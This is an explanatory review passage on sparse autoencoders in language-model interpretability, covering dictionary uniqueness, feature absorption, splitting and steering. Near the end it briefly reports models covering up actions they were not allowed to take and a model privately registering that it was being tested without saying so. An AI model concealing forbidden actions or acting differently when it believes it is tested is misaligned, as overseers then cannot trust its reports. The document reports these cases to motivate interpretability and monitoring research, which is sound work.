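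One dictionary latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations repeatedly conflicted with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. The disputed sentences often did look ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences and rejected 25 per cent of the labels. An ordinary probe could also find such errors once the researchers knew to look. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a classifier using 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe. The probe and the larger classifier were fitted to the faulty labels, while the latent's direction was learned without labels.

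## Whether selective units are the network's own features

The latent for ungrammatical sentences encouragingly picked out a real property of text without any labels. But a latent can be selective and fit its description while reflecting only the text or the sparsity penalty, rather than anything the network computes with. Mathematicians have worked out when sparse data allow only one dictionary. Experimenters have checked whether learned latents recur across training runs and whether they depend on the network having learned anything.

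### When only one dictionary fits the data

Suppose every activation vector is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, y = Aa, where the columns of A are the directions and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. Reordering the directions along with their activations, or doubling the length of one direction and halving its activations, leaves y unchanged. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) asked when any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data with equally sparse codes must match the original, except for such reordering and rescaling.

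Their main requirement is the spark condition, under which two different k-sparse codes never produce the same vector. The three atoms in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees meet it for k = 1, because no two of them lie on the same line, but fail it for k = 2, because d₁ + d₃ = d₂ gives one vector two codes. In general, every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent, which takes at least 2k dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons and fewer than a hundred active features would have far more dimensions than this minimum.

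The proof is short for k = 1, when each input contains one feature. The data then lie on m lines through the origin. Any other dictionary that uses one atom per input needs an atom on each line, so if it has only m atoms, it has exactly one on each line. With k = 2, inputs that contain French and chess lie in one plane, and inputs that contain French and recipes lie in another. The planes meet only along the French direction, so the data determine that direction even if French never occurs alone.

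This argument needs data covering different combinations of features. Hillar and Sommer proved that k + 1 random inputs for each possible set of k features are enough, or (k + 1) × C(m, k) inputs in total for m features.

| Features (m) | Active at once (k) | Inputs that guarantee uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 665 million |
| 16,000 | 80 | about 10²¹⁹ |

Nobody will ever collect 10²¹⁹ activation vectors, but these numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved weaker guarantees for noisy data. They showed that some or all of the directions can still be recovered if the spark condition fails, the researcher overestimates the number of features, or the number of combinations in the data grows only as a power of the number of features.

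Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment that resembles the interpretability researcher's situation. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16 by 16 pixel patches of photographs into half as many numbers, then learned a dictionary from the result. The atoms looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated each unit's activation with the original patches, they found the striped patterns of Olshausen and Field. The code was still there after the mixing, although nobody could have read it from the atoms.

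The theorems assume that a sparse code generated the data, so they cannot show that one generated a language model's activations. There are reasons to doubt that one did. Learned dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the error may not be noise. Some features may be active for most inputs, and others may occupy a plane or a curve instead of a line. Some combinations of features never occur, since nothing can be a labrador without being a dog.

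Researchers also don't know how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the uniqueness result to dictionaries of other sizes. If a model has M features, with at most K active at a time, and its inputs richly cover all the combinations, then every dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly must use at least K units on some inputs. An exact dictionary with fewer than M units must use at least 2K on some inputs.

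Peng and colleagues' second result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. A dictionary of size m recovers a feature if the share of inputs that contain it exceeds a constant times the combined share of all the features beyond the m most common. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers about √m features, up to a constant factor. For 131,072 latents, √m is about 360. Their simulations recovered far more, so the guarantee is probably loose. They acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong uniqueness result as evidence against its premise, and they base their case on predictions about trained autoencoders.

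### Interpretable latents from networks that learned nothing

If a good description showed that a latent came from what the network had learned, latents from an untrained network should not have good descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. One kind of copy had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the input vectors for each token, and randomized everything else. A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they replaced each embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so that a token had a different vector every time it appeared.

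Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions and kept 32 of them active per token. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

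A random network can produce selective latents because it still gives each word a consistent vector. Suppose a latent responds only to the word "Tuesday", which makes up one token in 20,000. Its lifetime sparseness is almost 1, and the description "the word Tuesday" predicts its activations perfectly, even though the network may have learned nothing about Tuesdays. The latent is selective because the word is rare in the text. In the control, where a word has no consistent vector, the description predicts activations no better than chance.

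Heap's team did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. This entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all of the activation and three bits if eight tokens share it equally. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as it should if later latents respond to more abstract things, but generally stayed low in the random models. High entropy does not prove abstraction, though, because the noise control also had high entropy.

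Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The record of a game has no symbol for a knight fork, so a network has to compute it. The method is harder to defend for language models, because many of the things we can name in a text already appear there as words.

Autoencoders, like networks, need a control. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers constrained an autoencoder so that its directions barely moved from their random starting values. It scored close to a fully trained one on several common tests. A latent passes a harder test if silencing it damages the network's predictions in the expected place, as happened with the Arabic-script latent. Latents from a random network can't pass this test because the network makes no useful predictions to damage.

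### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the network and the text the same and changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. With 131,000 latents trained on one feedforward network (a layer's block of neurons) in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features recurred across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

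If the conditions for uniqueness held and training always found the best dictionary, nearly all the latents would recur. The 30 per cent figure shows that at least one of these assumptions fails, but not which one.

The latents that recur across training runs seem to matter most. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in a new run, across seeds, models, layers, dictionary sizes and designs. Stable latents carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms of the text.

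Unstable latents still captured some real structure, however. Autoencoders trained on artificial data, where each feature spanned several dimensions, found the right subspace in every run but divided it among latents differently. The same happens with the three atoms in the plane when inputs point in every direction equally often, so two runs can find the same plane but represent it with entirely different latents.

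Peng and colleagues predicted that the features of a small dictionary would reappear in larger ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts from two models, each of which turns a whole text into one vector. Two latents matched if their atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of latents for Google's model and 69 per cent for Nvidia's had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents. Principal components from the same collections mostly had no matches, and at most 15 per cent matched.

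These results are compatible with the 30 per cent found by Paulo and Belrose. Most latents in a very large dictionary respond to rare things, while a small dictionary mainly covers common things, and Peng's team found that common features persisted more often. The match criterion, a similarity of 0.7, is also fairly loose. It is far above the 0.02 or so expected of unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions, but only about half of an atom's squared length lies along another atom at that similarity.

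Finding the same latent in several autoencoders doesn't show that it is meaningful, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. Two autoencoders trained on the same random network might well both learn a latent for "Tuesday". Autoencoders trained with different seeds can also learn different latents. Reading neurons directly, as Cammarata recommends, avoids this problem because a trained network has only one set of neurons.

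### How the penalty silences a general latent

Some errors remain even when training finds the best possible dictionary. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "snake" by a perpendicular direction n, both of length 1. The word "sun" produces s, and the word "snake" produces s + n. Two different dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly.

| | Accurate dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
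|---|---|---|
| Atoms | s and n | s and (s + n)/√2 |
| Activations for "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations for "snake" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total activation for "snake" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents for "snake" | 2 | 1 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss whether the penalty applies to total activation or to the number of active latents. Its first latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "snake". David Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption in 2024 and showed mathematically why it lowers the loss when the specific feature occurs only with the general one.

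Absorption raises selectivity and lowers accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens of a text about reptiles, 60 start with S and ten of those are "snake". If the general latent stops firing on "snake", its activation density drops from 6 to 5 per cent and, if its responses are all equal, its lifetime sparseness rises from 0.94 to 0.95. Its precision is still 100 per cent, but its recall falls to 83 per cent. As with the "living room" latent, testing only activating passages would not reveal the error.

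The network is the same under either dictionary. A later layer that reads the direction s gets 1 from "snake" in both cases, since 1.41 times the absorbing atom contains one unit of s. The model still represents the first letter of "snake", though someone who relied on the silent latent would conclude that it does not.

Peng and colleagues observed this pattern in real dictionaries by testing how often the latent for the prefix "a" responded to inputs with each longer prefix.

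| Longer prefix | Response rate, 512 latents | Response rate, 2,048 latents |
|---|---|---|
| ah | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| ab | 96 per cent | 24 per cent |
| ap | 88 per cent | 34 per cent |
| as | 99 per cent | 39 per cent |

The larger dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which responded to 78 to 89 per cent of the cases with its prefix. The general latent's response rate fell for those three prefixes and stayed at 100 per cent for "ah".

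In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) showed how general the problem is by deriving conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must meet. For two latents whose atoms meet at an angle θ, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of (z₂ − z̄₂)/z̄₂ over the inputs on which latent 1 is silent, where z₂ is latent 2's activation and z̄₂ is its average over all inputs. Two sparse, independent latents easily meet this condition because latent 2 varies over its whole range whether or not latent 1 is active.

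Suppose latent 1 stands for dogs and latent 2 for labradors. The labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is, so every result is (0 − average)/average, or −1. The condition then holds only if cos θ is 1, which means the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary of this kind therefore never contains a latent that is active only when another one is.

Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. He checked about 14 million pairs, drawn from 3,700 sufficiently active latents, and found no violations on text like the training data. He did find violations when he applied the autoencoder to other layers, to French and German text or to computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active almost everywhere, including wherever a latent for words like "as" was active.

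A dictionary's lack of hierarchy is therefore evidence about the objective, not the network. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he derived them for an ideal dictionary without an encoder, so a trained autoencoder could have further distortions.

### Splitting and the choice of L0

Dorrell's condition leaves a dictionary two ways to represent dogs. In absorption, the dog latent remains but responds only to dogs that have no latent of their own. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces the dog latent with one for each breed. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 text split into latents for digits, letters and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

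An L1 penalty sets no limit on how finely features split. Suppose an input contains one feature at strength 3 and a perpendicular feature at strength 4. Representing it with two latents takes a total activation of 7, but a single latent whose atom points in the input's direction takes only 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. With unlimited latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty gives each distinct direction in the data its own atom. Every latent would then be extremely selective, but the dictionary would just list the inputs.

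The incentive is different in TopK autoencoders, which do not penalize the strength of the latents. With k = 1, only the absorbing dictionary can rebuild "snake" exactly, but with k = 2 both dictionaries can, and the objective does not favor either.

Peng and colleagues argue that large enough dictionaries with a suitable k recover general and specific features together. Absorption moves the general feature's strength into the specific latent. This works only if the specific feature is never stronger than the general one, because otherwise the general latent would need a negative activation. Their theorem rules out absorption by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger. The latents' atoms may still differ from the network's directions, but each latent should be active for the right inputs.

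The measurements partly support them. As the dictionaries grew, recovery of the prefix "a" first fell and then rose again. Across letter prefixes, places and biological species, average recovery was highest at the two largest sizes. The largest dictionary for Google's model also contained about 115,000 pairs in which one latent's activity implied another's. For example, activity in a latent for hash browns implied activity in one for potatoes, which in turn implied activity in one for food. When Peng's team gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip for the prefix "a" disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from setting L0, the number of active latents, too low. The models tested produce one vector per text, so the result still needs to be repeated on the hidden layers of language models.

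An L0 that is too high also reduces feature recovery. In an artificial test with 128 known features, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them with k = 20 and 23.4 per cent with k = 50. In Conjecture's tests, too weak a penalty also led to poor recovery. Nobody knows the right k for a language model.

### Features that are active half the time

Some latents are not selective, despite the penalty. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) found latents in Google's Gemma 2 that were active for 10 to 50 per cent of inputs and came in pairs with opposite directions. When Sun's team allowed negative activations, the pairs disappeared.

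Dorrell worked out why a sparse autoencoder can use two latents for a single variable. If the sparsity penalty is weak, the autoencoder does best by setting the decoder's bias to the variable's median. Suppose the variable is how strongly a text expresses some property. If the strength is zero for 60 per cent of texts, the median is zero and one latent is enough. If it is zero for only 40 per cent, the median is above zero, so one latent codes the texts above the median and another, pointing the opposite way, codes the texts below it. This second latent is most active when the property is absent.

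The calculation explains why no dense latent was active more than half of the time. It also shows that a dictionary can split one of the network's features into two latents, neither of which measures the feature on its own. An autoencoder trained on a layer with a sentiment variable, like the one Radford and colleagues found in a single neuron, would probably learn one latent for praise and another for complaint.

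### Circles and curves

Other features need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle. If the days were evenly spaced, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, and their directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A dictionary can fit this circle with seven latents, one per day. Each latent is highly selective and easy to name, but a list of their names would omit the order of the days, and a model needs that order to work out what comes two days after Friday.

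The uniqueness theorems also do not apply to a quantity that varies smoothly around a circle, such as the time of day. Twelve latents could each cover a two-hour arc, and shifting all twelve by an hour would fit the data equally well if all times were equally common. Training with two different seeds would give different latents for the same circle, like the unstable latents that Gerasimov's team traced to stable subspaces. A bigger dictionary would divide the circle into shorter arcs, so its latents would look more selective without being closer to what the network represents.

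Newer methods build this kind of structure into the dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe some that look for subspaces or manifolds (curved surfaces) and others that use how features change over a passage. A dictionary that selects two directions together as a block could represent the circle of days as one unit, with the angle as part of its activation.

Researchers have also changed the design to prevent absorption. In a nested dictionary, the first latents must reconstruct the input as well as they can by themselves, and later ones add detail. If only the "starts with S" latent is available for "snake", the squared error is 2 when that latent is inactive and 1 when it responds at full strength, so the nested objective favors a response. Other designs allow a specific latent to be active only when its parent is active.

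Each of these remedies addresses a particular objection but adds an assumption. A dictionary with gates between parent and child features will return parent and child features, just as a dictionary of single directions splits a circle into separate points. Researchers therefore need to judge these remedies with evidence that does not come from the dictionary's own objective.

### What steering can establish

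The main evidence of that kind comes from interventions. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of an atom to the network's activations and observes the output. If the output changes as expected from the atom's label, the atom's direction affects the network. A careful edit changes only the chosen latent and leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in the activations. Otherwise, the observed change mixes the effect of the edit with damage from imperfect reconstruction.

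Even a clean edit can mislead, as in a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. In a small version of it, a layer has three neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 equal 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so neuron 1 has no effect on it.

A researcher moves a positive text's activations along the direction (1, 1, 0) to the position a negative text's would have. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to −1. The edit reverses the answer as predicted, but it does so by changing neuron 2, which plays no part when the network runs normally. The network then uses neuron 3, which the edit leaves unchanged.

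Removing a feature can make it seem unused when the network does use it. If two groups of units can each do the same job, as in many of Yavuz's experiments, removing one may change nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Successful steering supports a claim well above the lowest level but below the highest.

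How well a method steers a model is also separate from whether it finds the network's own features. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the average difference between raw activations scored 84.5, and a similar method using autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

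One approach is to examine a latent's connections to the rest of the network. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. If this holds up, researchers could use these connections to separate the latents that later layers use from those that merely summarize the text.

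### Where research stood in December 2026

Two of the laboratories that did most to develop sparse autoencoders have moved away from the goal of a complete list of features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

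Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written text may miss more. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, such as trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The change also reflects experience with the method. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have improved faster. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitors, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

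*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt vector match the original. This autoencoder's code is a passage of text instead of a few active latents, so the method needs no selective units. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

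This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. However, a description can rebuild a vector accurately and still mention things that no later layer uses.

Peng and colleagues want larger autoencoders with a better choice of k, which they expect to recover more features and more stable ones. Dorrell hopes for different tools with more realistic assumptions. In the meantime, he proposes his conditions as an easy check on whether a dictionary still fits the data it is applied to.
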